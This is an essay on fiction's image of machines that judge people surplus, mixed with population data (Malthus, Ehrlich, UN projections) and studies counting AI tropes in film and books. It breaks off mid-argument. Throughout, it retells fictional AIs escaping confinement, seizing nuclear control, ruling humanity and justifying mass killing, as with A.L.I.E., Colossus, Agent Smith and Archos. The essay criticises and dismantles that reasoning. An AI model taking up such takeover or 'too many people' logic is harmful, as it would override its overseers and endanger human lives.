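# Machines that judge people surplus: the image in fiction, its effect on public fear of AI, and real disputes about the value of human lives

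## What does it mean to call people surplus?

A machine that decides there are too many people, or that people have outlived their use, is a stock figure of science fiction. Often its makers built it to help. One of the simplest examples is A.L.I.E., a machine in the American television series *The 100* whose single core command is to make life better. When its creator asks how it would do that, A.L.I.E. proposes to fix the root problem, which it says is "too many people." According to the plot summary on the fan encyclopedia Fandom, A.L.I.E. escapes in 2052, hacks several countries' launch codes and starts a nuclear war that is meant to kill 6.5 billion people but kills almost 11 billion.

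A shop's stock is surplus only in relation to what its customers will buy, and people can be surplus only in relation to something else, such as a harvest, a forest, a payroll or a plan. Surplus people are those whom someone, or a machine in a story, regards as too many, too harmful, no longer needed or in the way. Stories tend to treat these judgements as one, though each is a different kind of claim.

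- People are too many. This is a claim about number: an island grows food for 800 people, and 1,000 live there.
- People are too harmful. This is a claim about conduct: a fishing town has emptied the bay, and would have emptied it just as fast with half the inhabitants and bigger nets.
- People are no longer needed. This is a claim about usefulness: a factory owner installs machines that do the work of every employee.
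- People are in the way. This is a claim about obstruction: a government wants to flood a valley for a dam, and a village stands in it.

Doubling the island's harvest would resolve the complaint that there are too many people, but the village in the valley would still be in the way of the dam. Even one person, such as a night watchman, can be in the way. The complaints also have different remedies, and none of the obvious ones involves killing anybody: more food or fewer births, smaller nets, new jobs or an income without a job, and another site for the dam. None of these complaints leads to A.L.I.E.'s missiles without the further premise that the purpose matters more than the people, which a scriptwriter can easily leave unstated.

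The number of people and their conduct are especially easy to confuse, because more people usually do more of whatever people do. According to a footnote in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, population growth can worsen environmental damage, but a sustainable future "hinges more on human behaviours than on human numbers." Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the wealthiest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of the world's resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On those figures, a machine that diagnosed "too many people" and eliminated the poorer half would leave more than nine-tenths of the resource use in place, and could leave most of the environmental damage too.

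### The Malthusian argument

The classic argument that there are too many people comes from *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, which the English economist Thomas Malthus published in 1798.

1. Left unchecked, a population multiplies. Malthus supposed that it would double every twenty-five years, in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.
2. The food supply grows only by addition. At best, he thought, each twenty-five years would add the same amount again: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
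3. Repeated doubling overtakes repeated addition, whatever the starting point. After nine such periods, or 225 years, the population would be 512 times its original size and the food supply 10 times.
4. People cannot live without food, so something must hold their numbers down to what the food will support. Either parents have fewer children, or more people die of hunger, disease and war.
5. Growing more food brings only temporary relief, because better-fed people raise more children and the shortage returns.

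The shortage follows from the first two steps, but those steps are claims about how fast things actually grow, and neither has held up well. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that any steady growth must eventually reach a limit on a finite planet. This is true, since a population growing at one per cent a year doubles roughly every seventy years, and no planet can sustain that forever. But the dispute then depends entirely on whether growth stays steady.

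The five steps are also only a prediction of what will happen to births and deaths. Nobody is assigned to make it happen, whereas in *The 100* a machine takes on that task.

### Ehrlich's forecast and what happened

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist who died in March 2026, made the most famous modern version of the argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife, Anne. He declared in the prologue that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a fairly sympathetic obituary, says the Ehrlichs thought India was doomed and expected England not to exist by 2000. It calls the warnings overstated but "at least plausible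 at the time", and notes that older scientists were issuing similar ones.

Besides making predictions, Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, and "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) recounts his support for pressing the Indian government to sterilise men who already had a certain number of children, with American helicopters and surgical instruments to help. Its subtitle accuses him of wishing billions of people dead. That goes too far as a description of the sterilisation scheme, which was bad enough but would have prevented births by force. A.L.I.E. ignores the difference between preventing births and killing people who exist, but that difference matters whenever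 anyone talks about "reducing the population".

Famines on the scale Ehrlich predicted did not come. The figures here are from Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of him. World population rose from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion today, while the daily calories available per person have grown by more than a third since the 1960s. The death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023. Life expectancy is a better test, because a death rate can fall simply because a population is young, and it rose from 57 years to 73. Undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, though the size of that drop is less certain than the other figures because the two percentages may not cover the same countries or use the same method.

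Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 he chose five metals, worth $1,000 together, and bet that they would cost more in real terms by 1990. Their real price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ten years of metal prices are weak evidence about the Earth's long-run capacity.

So food production grew faster than population, contrary to Malthus's second step. His first step failed more slowly but perhaps more thoroughly. Women worldwide had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, Swiaczny told dpa-AFX. China limited families to one child by law, but fertility has also dropped without such a law, to about 1.4 births per woman in Uruguay and below 1.2 in Thailand, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

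Demographers call this pattern the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while families stay large, so the population grows rapidly. Later, families shrink, births and deaths balance again at a low level, and growth stops or turns into decline. Ehrlich was writing in the middle of the period of rapid growth.

### Where the numbers are heading

The UN Population Division expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years earlier. The 2024 edition of its projections is still the current one on its site. Budget cuts have delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter on international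 cooperation.

The peak is expected because fertility, the average number of live births per woman, is falling. The UN puts world fertility at 2.25 in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990, and projects that it will reach 2.1 by the late 2040s. In countries where few children die, about 2.1 is the replacement level, at which each generation is the same size as the one before it. More than half of all countries are already below it. Their populations need not shrink at once, because the large generations born in earlier decades are still having children. This momentum, which comes from the number of parents rather than the size of their families, accounts for 79 per cent of the growth that the UN expects between now and 2054.

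Growth and decline are also happening in different places, so a worry about overpopulation can be reasonable in one country and absurd in another. In 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia, the population had already peaked by 2024, and the UN projects that China will lose more than half of its people by 2100. In another 126, the population will probably keep growing until at least 2054, and in nine of those, including Niger and Somalia, it will double.

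Some economists think fertility is falling faster than the UN projects. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University argue that world fertility has probably already dropped below replacement. They put the global replacement level nearer 2.2 than 2.1, which is roughly where world fertility now stands, because more children die young in poor countries. They also dispute the UN's assumption that fertility will recover slightly in countries where it is very low. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found 219 national trends pointing downward and none levelling off. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3 per cent below the UN's projections. They estimate that the world's population will peak at about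 9 billion around 2056.

According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), none of the usual explanations for falling birth rates fits the pattern. The abstract's proposed cause is a conjecture that modern life itself makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. A trend that nobody can explain could reverse, and the UN sees a one-in-five chance that world population will not peak this century. Still, forecasters mainly disagree about how soon decline will begin. When *The 100* first aired, in 2014, the UN still thought that growth would probably outlast the century. In the show, A.L.I.E.'s war in 2052 kills more people than the UN's central projection now shows alive in any year.

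dpa-AFX reports that experts believe the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under ideal conditions, but not under present ones. A population forecast alone can't establish that any number is too many, because that depends on what the people are too many for. For a person the answer might be the food supply or the state of the forests, while for a machine it depends on what the machine is there to do. Explaining this requires a few terms from artificial intelligence.

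### Machines and their objectives

An AI system is a computer system that does things that ordinarily take human intelligence, such as recognising a face, steering a car or answering a question. The term covers both a spam filter and A.L.I.E., so you can infer very little from it about how capable or dangerous a given system is.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it a passage, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and they may connect it to other software so it can send messages or run programs. Nobody writes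 its answers in advance, so even its developers cannot look up what it will do in a new situation.

An objective is the quantity or goal that a machine is built, trained or told to pursue. A thermostat is built to keep a room at 20 degrees. A language model is first trained to predict text, and a user may later tell it to book a flight. These objectives can conflict, and a system that did well on its training objective may pursue something slightly different once it is in use. A machine, such as a thermostat, can have an objective without wanting anything in the way a person does.

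Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. This is difficult because people intend far more than they say. "Make life better" doesn't specify whose life, how to measure the improvement, or which methods are off limits. A person would fill these gaps without noticing them, and would assume that the people whose lives are to improve should survive the process. A.L.I.E.'s creator locks the machine up before the war because of its answer about "too many people". Long after the war, she apologises for never teaching it that the way you reach a goal matters as well as the goal itself.

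Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. A system could do exactly what its user intends while the user regards another group of people as surplus, and the fault would then lie in the user's intention.

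## Where did the image come from, and how common is it?

A.L.I.E.'s story combines two ideas that writers developed separately. The machine comes from fiction about redundancy, in which authors from the 1860s onward imagined devices that outdo people and leave them without a purpose. Few of these authors cared how many people there were. The complaint that there are too many people comes from fiction about overpopulation, which described crowds, ration queues and harassed officials, usually without a thinking machine.

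Both kinds of story owe something to Malthus. Charles Darwin built his theory of natural selection on Malthus's argument that living things produce more offspring than can survive, and fiction about redundant people was first written by a reader of Darwin.

### Redundancy, from Butler to Vonnegut

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines had developed, from the lever to the steamship, far faster than any animal or plant. Human choice shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, he said, because people kept the better designs and scrapped the others. If that continued, he thought, machines would surpass people, who would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

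Butler expected machines to outrank people but not to kill them, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. The machines would look after people as livestock, and people might even live better than before. He still ended by calling for war to the death against every machine.

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's novel about an imaginary country, a professor persuaded the inhabitants that machines would supplant humanity, and wondered whether people might end up as a sort of parasite on them. The inhabitants destroyed every type of machine invented in the previous 271 years. The fear of replacement led to a civil war between supporters and opponents of machinery that is said to have halved the population, with all of the killing done by people rather than machines.

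In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, robots make human workers redundant and later exterminate humanity. The play also introduced the word "robot". Its robots are living workers that a factory on a remote island grows from artificial tissue. Their designer, young Rossum, left out everything a person does not need for jobs such as weaving or calculating, including the ability to feel happy or play the violin. The factory's director, Domin, says the best worker is the cheapest one.

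In the older English version of the play, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, the price of a robot has dropped from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years, and a robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Any factory that does not buy robots will go out of business. Alquist, the head of construction, says that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees and considers this the goal. He says that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

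Ten years later, workers have risen up and smashed robots, other people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper then reports another week without a single birth. Nobody has been sterilised, and Čapek never settles why births have stopped. Nana, a devout servant, thinks God is punishing people for trying to make people. Dr Gall, who runs the physiology department, admits that scientists do not understand it, then suggests that the cause is too much labour and that "mankind is actually no longer needed", as if the robots had offended nature. In David Wyllie's more recent translation, Alquist gives a third explanation, which the Selver and Playfair version leaves out. He says that people who no longer have to work or suffer live only for pleasure, and that women will not bear children for men who have become unnecessary.

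Humanity is already dying out before the robots' worldwide revolt, and people could still try to stop the decline. In the Selver and Playfair version, universities petition for limits on robot production because they fear humanity will go extinct. The company's shareholders refuse to consider limits, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep placing orders. Gall says people would stone anyone who proposed stopping production altogether, because robots are so convenient.

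Then the mail boat brings bales of leaflets printed with the robots' manifesto. In it, the robots declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than man, and call man their parasite, the word Butler's professor had used. They order all robots to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. Their complaint is that people are useless, not that there are too many of them, since robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. A robot named Radius has already told Domin's wife, Helena, that people do nothing but talk and give orders. When the robots storm the factory, they spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

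The robots are wrong to think they can do without people, because they cannot reproduce and Helena has burned the only manuscript that explains how to make them. In the last act they beg Alquist to rediscover the method, but he cannot.

In "With Folded Hands" (1947), by the American writer Jack Williamson, machines make people useless but protect them rather than kill them. Humanoids arrive in a small town with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over the driving, the cooking and the shaving, because people might hurt themselves. They confiscate dangerous tools, fit doors that only a humanoid can open, and perform brain surgery on anyone who remains unhappy. By the end, Underhill, who used to sell a rival brand of robot, sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left that he is allowed to do. Isaac Asimov had already given his fictional robots a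 First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Williamson's story is close to what would follow if a machine took the second half of that law literally.

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), machines put people out of work without having any plans for them. Engineers have recorded the movements of the best machinists on tape, and the tapes run the factories. A computer called EPICAC works out how many goods the country needs. The state provides for the people who have lost their jobs, giving them housing, appliances and a choice between the army and a public works corps, but they have nothing to do that anyone needs. A visiting foreign ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, suggests asking EPICAC what people are for. Vonnegut leaves the question unanswered, and his rebels smash the machines but soon start repairing them for fun.

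### Overpopulation without a thinking machine

Harry Harrison's *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966) is set in 1999 in a New York of 35 million people. A policeman investigates a murder while water runs short, food riots break out and strangers move into any spare room. One character blames the opponents of birth control at length. As in Malthus's essay, misery limits the population without anyone deciding that people should die, and there is no villain whose removal would help.

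The film version, *Soylent Green* (1973), adds a company that secretly processes corpses into food, which is the part most people remember. This gives the story of overcrowding its villains and literally turns people into goods, but the villains are executives, not machines.

In Vonnegut's short story "2 B R 0 2 B" (1962), human officials enforce the kind of arithmetic a murderous machine might use. Medicine has abolished ageing, and the United States holds its population at forty million by letting a newborn live only if somebody volunteers to die. A man whose wife has had triplets can find only one volunteer, his grandfather. He shoots the obstetrician, then a woman from the agency that runs the gas chambers, then himself, which makes room for all three children.

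In 2008 the Spanish demographer Andreu Domingo gave the name "demodystopias" to dystopias that population change brings about, or in which population is a leading theme. His study in *Population and Development Review* covers more than overcrowding. As birth rates fell, writers also took up ageing, population decline and migration. In P. D. James's *The Children of Men* (1992), humanity has become infertile and births have stopped, as in *R.U.R.*, but there are no robots. Overpopulation was the main demographic fear of a particular period, roughly the one in which Ehrlich was writing.

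### Where the two lines meet

The film *Logan's Run* (1976), loosely based on a 1967 novel by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson, combines both halves of the image. After war, overpopulation and pollution, the survivors live under a dome where machines provide everything and, as in Domin's paradise, nobody has to work. A computer runs the city and does the job of Vonnegut's officials. To prevent crowding like Harrison's, it keeps the population in balance by ending every life at thirty, in a public ceremony that the inhabitants believe offers rebirth.

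Even here, the computer only enforces a limit, and the film does not show it working out that one is necessary. In the complete image, the machine itself decides that people are surplus. Stanisław Lem had written a comic story with a similar idea in the 1950s, about a machine that brings order to a society by disposing of its citizens. Later films and series in which a machine passes judgement on humanity include *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *The Matrix* (1999) and *The 100*.

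These works resemble each other, but it would take letters, drafts or interviews to show that one author borrowed from another. Some of the resemblance probably comes from the subject, since anyone who writes about machines that do all the work eventually has to decide what happens to the workers.

### Four pairs of hopes and fears

The most widely used classification of such stories comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four parallel pairs. The hope and the fear in each pair differ in whether humans are in control.

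| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| **Immortality:** AI gives people much longer lives. | **Inhumanity:** people lose their identity, for example by swapping so much of themselves for machinery that nobody recognisable is left. |
| **Ease:** AI frees people from work. | **Obsolescence:** people become redundant. |
| **Gratification:** AI fulfils people's desires, for example as a perfect companion. | **Alienation:** people become redundant to each other. |
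| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over others. | **Uprising:** AI turns against people. |

*R.U.R.* presents two of these pairs in order. Domin promises ease, and the empty maternity wards show obsolescence. Governments then buy robot soldiers to gain dominance, which leads to an uprising. Alquist's speech about men and women who no longer need one another adds some alienation.

Stories in which machines judge people surplus combine obsolescence, which supplies the motive, with uprising, which supplies the violence. Either can occur alone. The idle citizens of *Player Piano* are obsolete, but no machine wishes them harm. A machine that fights back when someone tries to switch it off is staging an uprising, whether or not it thinks people are useful. In the manifesto in *R.U.R.*, the robots connect the two by arguing that people do nothing and should therefore be killed. That conclusion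 doesn't follow from redundancy alone, and Williamson's humanoids instead wait hand and foot on people who have no function at all.

Overpopulation fits the scheme less well. A.L.I.E.'s verdict of "too many people" would apply to hard-working people as much as to idle ones, so it is not a judgement of obsolescence. The war is not quite an uprising either, since A.L.I.E. is still following its core command to make life better. Classifying *The 100* as an uprising story because of the missiles would leave out why A.L.I.E. launched them.

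A classification of this kind also cannot show how common a fear is. Cave and Dihal's three hundred works may establish that a fear recurs, but they include non-fiction as well as fiction. To measure frequency, someone has to tag each story in a sample.

### Counting the stories

Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the interfaces in science fiction, compiled a list of films and television shows about AI for *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on his blog. He started with examples that participants listed at a workshop in Norway, then added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The published list has 119 entries, from *Metropolis* (1927) to television shows of the late 2010s. It includes *Logan's Run*, *Colossus* and the *Matrix* films but not *The 100*. Noessel left out most comedies because it is hard to separate the joke from the claim about AI.

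For each title he asked what it implied that people should expect from AI, and he called the answer a takeaway. One title could have several. This gave 35 takeaways, which Noessel ranked by frequency:

- The most common was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by evil people using AI for evil ends.
- AI seeking to subjugate people came third.
- AI seeking to eliminate people came fourteenth, and people being immaterial to AI and its goals came fifteenth.
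- AI diminishing people, who come to depend on it and lose their skills, was nineteenth.
- AI as an "unreasonable optimizer", which pursues its goal in ways most people would reject, was twenty-third.

In Noessel's tally, machines on screen want to rule people (third place) more often than they want to exterminate them (fourteenth). The difference matters because a machine that wants to rule people still has a use for them, as Butler's machines did. The fifteenth takeaway, that people are immaterial to the machine, may be nearer to the fear of being surplus than the fourteenth, because such a machine could let people die without being hostile to them.

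None of the 35 takeaways concerns overpopulation, and none records why a machine wants to eliminate people. Noessel jokes that Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), wants to destroy humanity "because it's gross." His scheme would give that motive the same tag as self-defence or a calculation about food supplies.

The ranking has other weaknesses, most of which Noessel points out. He did the tagging himself and calls it more of a craft than a science. He gave a long television series the same weight as a single film, although viewers spent far more hours watching the series. Franchises count repeatedly, so the *Terminator* and *Transformers* films account for ten entries between them. The ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between them, so fourteenth place could mean many stories or few.

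Noessel then compared the takeaways with what AI professionals had asked for in manifestos and books. Twelve takeaways matched none of the professionals' concerns, and he thought storytellers should stop repeating them. He scored each title by giving a point for every takeaway that matched a concern, deducting five for every myth, and multiplying the total by the title's review rating. The television series *Person of Interest* came first in his mock awards ceremony. Indifference to people turns up repeatedly in the top ten. In "Autofac", an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, a corporate system that has evolved solely to maximise sales carries on with no regard for human welfare. Because he multiplied by review ratings, the ranking favours well-reviewed titles as well as plausible ones. The manifestos date from 2018 or earlier.

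*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AI systems, mainly from books. Six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan helped choose them. Of the 115, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, 7 in films and 3 in plays. Fifty-five came from Japan and 52 from the United States.

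The researchers recorded features such as friendliness, consciousness, language ability, human shape and connection to a network. They turned the measurable ones into scores between 0 and 1, and had a program group the systems that scored alike. Four groups emerged:

- Human-like characters, such as Osamu Tezuka's robot boy Atom, known in English as Astro Boy (46 systems).
- "Buddies", which are conscious helpers in the form of a vehicle or tool, such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (26).
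- Infrastructure, meaning networked systems that run facilities or whole societies, such as Skynet in *The Terminator* (25).
- Machines with little intelligence or flexibility (18).

A machine that manages a population fits most naturally in the infrastructure group, where every example dates from 1970 or later. The researchers connect this with the growth of computers and telecommunications. The 1970 starting point is also close to the height of alarm about overpopulation, so writers in that decade could draw on both computer networks and fears of a crowded planet. The timing suggests a link, but the study did not test for one.

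Osawa and colleagues recorded each system's task but not its motive, so their data do not distinguish machines that kill out of fear from machines that kill to save the forests. The data also cannot be used to estimate how common a stock figure is, because the researchers chose systems for variety. Where several were alike, they kept only the original, so a cliché copied fifty times would count once.

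None of these three studies isolates overpopulation as a machine's motive or measures the share of stories in which a machine judges people surplus. The image is familiar, but its frequency is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to choose a sample of stories without looking for the image, and separately code the reason for each killing.

### Helpful machines and other traditions

In the same studies, fiction does not look hostile to AI overall, despite its many murderous machines. Useful servants top Noessel's ranking, and when he scored the tone of each title from −2 (very negative about AI) to 2 (very positive), the average was only slightly below zero. The films of the 1920s were the darkest. Those of the 1950s were much warmer, thanks to robots such as Robby in *Forbidden Planet*, and from the 1980s the scores gradually became more balanced. Noessel could not fully explain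 his own chart, in which one trend line ended slightly above zero, so it supports little more than a description of "roughly neutral".

The fictional systems in the Japanese-led study are friendlier still. On a scale where 1 is friendliest to people, the human-like characters average 0.84 and the infrastructure group 0.82, even though it includes Skynet. The buddies score 0.56 and the simple machines 0.58. The average across the groups, weighted by their size, is about 0.73. The most common job among the human-like characters is housework.

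Computing researchers who refer to science fiction in their papers don't focus on killer robots either. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian.

Machine villains may be more useful to film-makers than their share of the stories suggests. Noessel observes that a murderous machine lets an audience hate an enemy without condemning any country or ideology. A benevolent superintelligence is hard to build a plot around because everything goes well.

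The helpful machine is also much older than the hostile robot of the twentieth century. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces it to the *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC, in which the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with understanding and speech to help him at his forge. The poem does not suggest that they make him redundant.

Most of the evidence still comes from a few countries. Noessel's list has some Japanese, Indian and European titles, such as *Ghost in the Shell* and the Tamil film *Enthiran*, but it is overwhelmingly in English. Nearly half of the systems in the study by Osawa and colleagues are Japanese, which makes it a better test, but it reports friendliness by type of machine and not by country, so it cannot settle the common belief that Japanese robots are kinder than American ones. The researchers also warn that their results may reflect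 a Japanese background and that other countries could show different trends. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) collects essays on how different parts of the world see intelligent machines. Such essays can show that the machine that calculates and kills is not a universal image, but nobody has yet counted machines' motives across those traditions.

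## By what reasoning do fictional machines decide that there are too many people?

The reasoning in a single story is fairly easy to analyze, though nobody has counted machines' motives across a sample of stories. The machine has a goal, some premises about people and the world, and a conclusion about what to do with people. Scriptwriters usually put one or two of the premises into the dialogue and leave the audience to supply the rest. We can test whether a premise is necessary by removing it and checking whether the machine would still reach its conclusion. In most of the famous stories, the machine would reach the same conclusion even if there were fewer people.

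### Lem's machine for perfect order

In "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a space traveller lands on a planet with empty cities and thousands of shiny discs arranged in neat patterns across the countryside. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* dates the story to 1954 and gives its other English title, "Phools", which is also the inhabitants' English name.

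In Lem's *Diarios de las estrellas* (Spanish edition, 1979), one of the last Phools explains what happened on their planet, which has priests, factory owners and workers. An inventor builds machines that run the factories unsupervised, and the workers lose their wages and starve beside warehouses full of cheap goods. The ruling council debates for a year. One member wants to remove nine of the inventor's ten eyes. The owners refuse to give up the machines, and an archpriest objects that a share of the profits would degrade the workers' souls. When the workers become threatening, the council commissions a governing machine that is strictly logical and immune to sentiment. It must establish perfect and absolute order, but it may only offer people choices, never command them, and the results should please the eye.

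The machine first sends out small black robots to buy all the unsold goods. They wear the brocade and weep synthetic tears over the sad books. This rescues the owners but does not help the workers. The machine then builds a dazzling palace and invites everyone inside. Millions go in, the machine turns them into discs, and the robots roll the discs out of the back.

When the council protests, the machine tells its members to look at themselves. Limbs stick out of them, some are fat and others thin, and they stop for no reason to gaze at flowers and clouds. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

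1. The planet must have perfect order.
2. Order means geometrical regularity.
3. Living bodies are irregular, and discs are regular.
4. Turning people into discs breaks no law if they walked in freely.
5. Therefore everyone who walks in should become a disc.

The machine's conclusion depends on its definition of order, which it takes to mean symmetry, whereas the council wanted obedient workers. Its reasoning doesn't depend on how many people there are, and would apply even to a planet with ten inhabitants. It also leaves out unemployment, which was the council's reason for wanting a machine.

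In this story the rulers, rather than the machine, judge people surplus. After the shock, they decide that the law is intact, the machine bears all the blame, and they can enjoy some peace now that it has swallowed the rebellious workers. The machine then offers to collect anyone whom a neighbour names. Each ruler fears being named first, so in a single night they send almost all of their own class to the palace. Lem took the joblessness behind the joke seriously, and on Lem.pl he counts unemployment caused by automation among the things that one of his early books predicted accurately.

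### Colossus and the problem of war

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two link up. When the governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile, and one destroys a Soviet town (Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, 2024). The computers merge, and Colossus announces to the world that it is now in charge.

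Colossus's goal is to prevent war. It reasons that people will keep starting wars unless they are forced to stop, and that a machine holding all the missiles can force them. It therefore concludes that it should rule. This conclusion depends on the premise about force, because if persuasion or treaties were enough, a machine with the same goal could leave people free. The speculative-fiction magazine Strange Horizons likewise says that to attain peace, Colossus must be able to control humanity, the greatest source of war.

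Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* does some arithmetic on the computer's behalf. It estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people throughout history, so for a machine that thinks in numbers, sacrificing a million to save another billion would be "a fantastic rate of return." This calculation depends on the forecast that those wars would otherwise happen, and the same analysis points out that people de-escalated the Cold War without a computer to rule them. The calculation also counts each life saved in favour of the plan, which is the opposite of judging that there are too many people.

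RetroZap's *Colossus* summarises the closing speech, in which the computer Colossus says it will now solve human problems such as famine, overpopulation and disease. In the opening speech, quoted in Frame Rated's *COLOSSUS*, the American president hopes to eliminate war, famine and suffering and to bring about "the human millennium". Colossus repeats his phrase and adds overpopulation to the list.

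Colossus doesn't explain how it would solve overpopulation, and calling it a problem is not an argument for killing people. Contraception or better harvests could also count as a solution, and curing disease would leave more people alive. A viewer might still fear that Colossus would kill people, since it has just blown up two missile silos with their crews as a lesson in obedience.

In an essay about intelligent machines, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) expected them to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and to cause unemployment as well. The machines would then have to suggest political and economic measures to compensate. He thought these suggestions could be useful if the machines were "properly 'motivated'", a condition that the builders of Colossus neglected.

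Colossus does treat certain people as surplus. It has Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin, shot because it considers him redundant as long as it has Forbin, its own designer. It also orders all 500,000 inhabitants of Crete to leave to make room for a bigger computer, but it doesn't have them killed.

The goal of preventing war does not explain this restraint towards humanity as a whole, since killing everyone would also end war. Colossus keeps people alive because it needs them to build its extensions and seems to want their admiration. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007) quotes it as saying, "We can co-exist, but only on my terms." According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the film's underlying message is that it is better to stay human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy. That objection to government by machine would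 apply even to a computer that never hurt anybody.

### Agent Smith and Archos

Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulated world of *The Matrix* (1999), gives the best-known speech of this kind. He tells a prisoner, Morpheus, that every other mammal instinctively reaches an equilibrium with its surroundings, but humans multiply until they have used up every resource and then move somewhere else. He says the only other organism that does this is a virus, and concludes that people are a plague and machines are the cure.

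Smith's speech begins with the Malthusian argument but leaves out the checks on population growth, and its biology is wrong. Mammal populations are limited by food, predators and disease, not by instinct, and without those limits mammals behave much as Smith says people do. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. With no predators, the herd grew to about 6,000 by 1963. It ate most of the lichen and collapsed, leaving 42 reindeer by 1966.

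Correcting Smith's biology would not defeat his argument, though, because the argument depends mostly on the word "plague". A doctor who treats an infection does not weigh the interests of the bacteria. By calling people a disease, Smith assumes that only the host matters, and he needs no further reasoning to justify the cure. If he had compared people to a badly behaved neighbour, the same facts about resources would support a complaint or a fine rather than extermination.

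The machines that Smith works for don't act on his speech. They keep billions of people alive in pods for power, so people are far from surplus to them. Smith's theory of the human species may be little more than disgust expressed in scientific terms. Soon after the speech, he sends the other agents out of the room and admits that he hates the place, particularly the smell, and needs information from Morpheus so that he can leave.

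In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), the artificial mind Archos values life and wants to study it, and it means to protect the natural world from human civilisation. In the opening conversation, before killing its creator, Archos also tells him that human beings exist to make ever more intelligent tools. It says they have now made their successor, so their task is complete and they have expired.

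Archos has two arguments, and they support different conclusions. If people are damaging the rest of nature, a machine could try to change what they do, and killing them would be one option among several. If people have served their purpose, no improvement in their behaviour would help. This second argument assumes that a species has a purpose, as a tin-opener does, but natural selection leaves behind whatever reproduces successfully and does not design anything for a later use. Even if people had existed to build Archos, finishing that task would not be a reason to kill them. Most people would say that a bus driver who has finished a working life should get a pension. An owner may throw away a tool only because the tool has no interests of its own, and Archos would need to show that the same is true of people.

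Smith and Archos would object to humans at any population size, because Smith considers them a virus and Archos considers them expired.

### A.L.I.E. and "too many people"

A.L.I.E., whose story opened with a command to make life better, is different, because it seems to want fewer people rather than none. Its plan to kill 6.5 billion people would have spared well over 4 billion of those who died. A reconstruction has to include several steps that the machine never says aloud:

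1. A.L.I.E. must make life better.
2. Life gets worse as more people share the same world.
3. With 6.5 billion fewer people, the survivors would live better.
4. Only the survivors' lives count towards the result.
5. Any means is acceptable if it produces the result.
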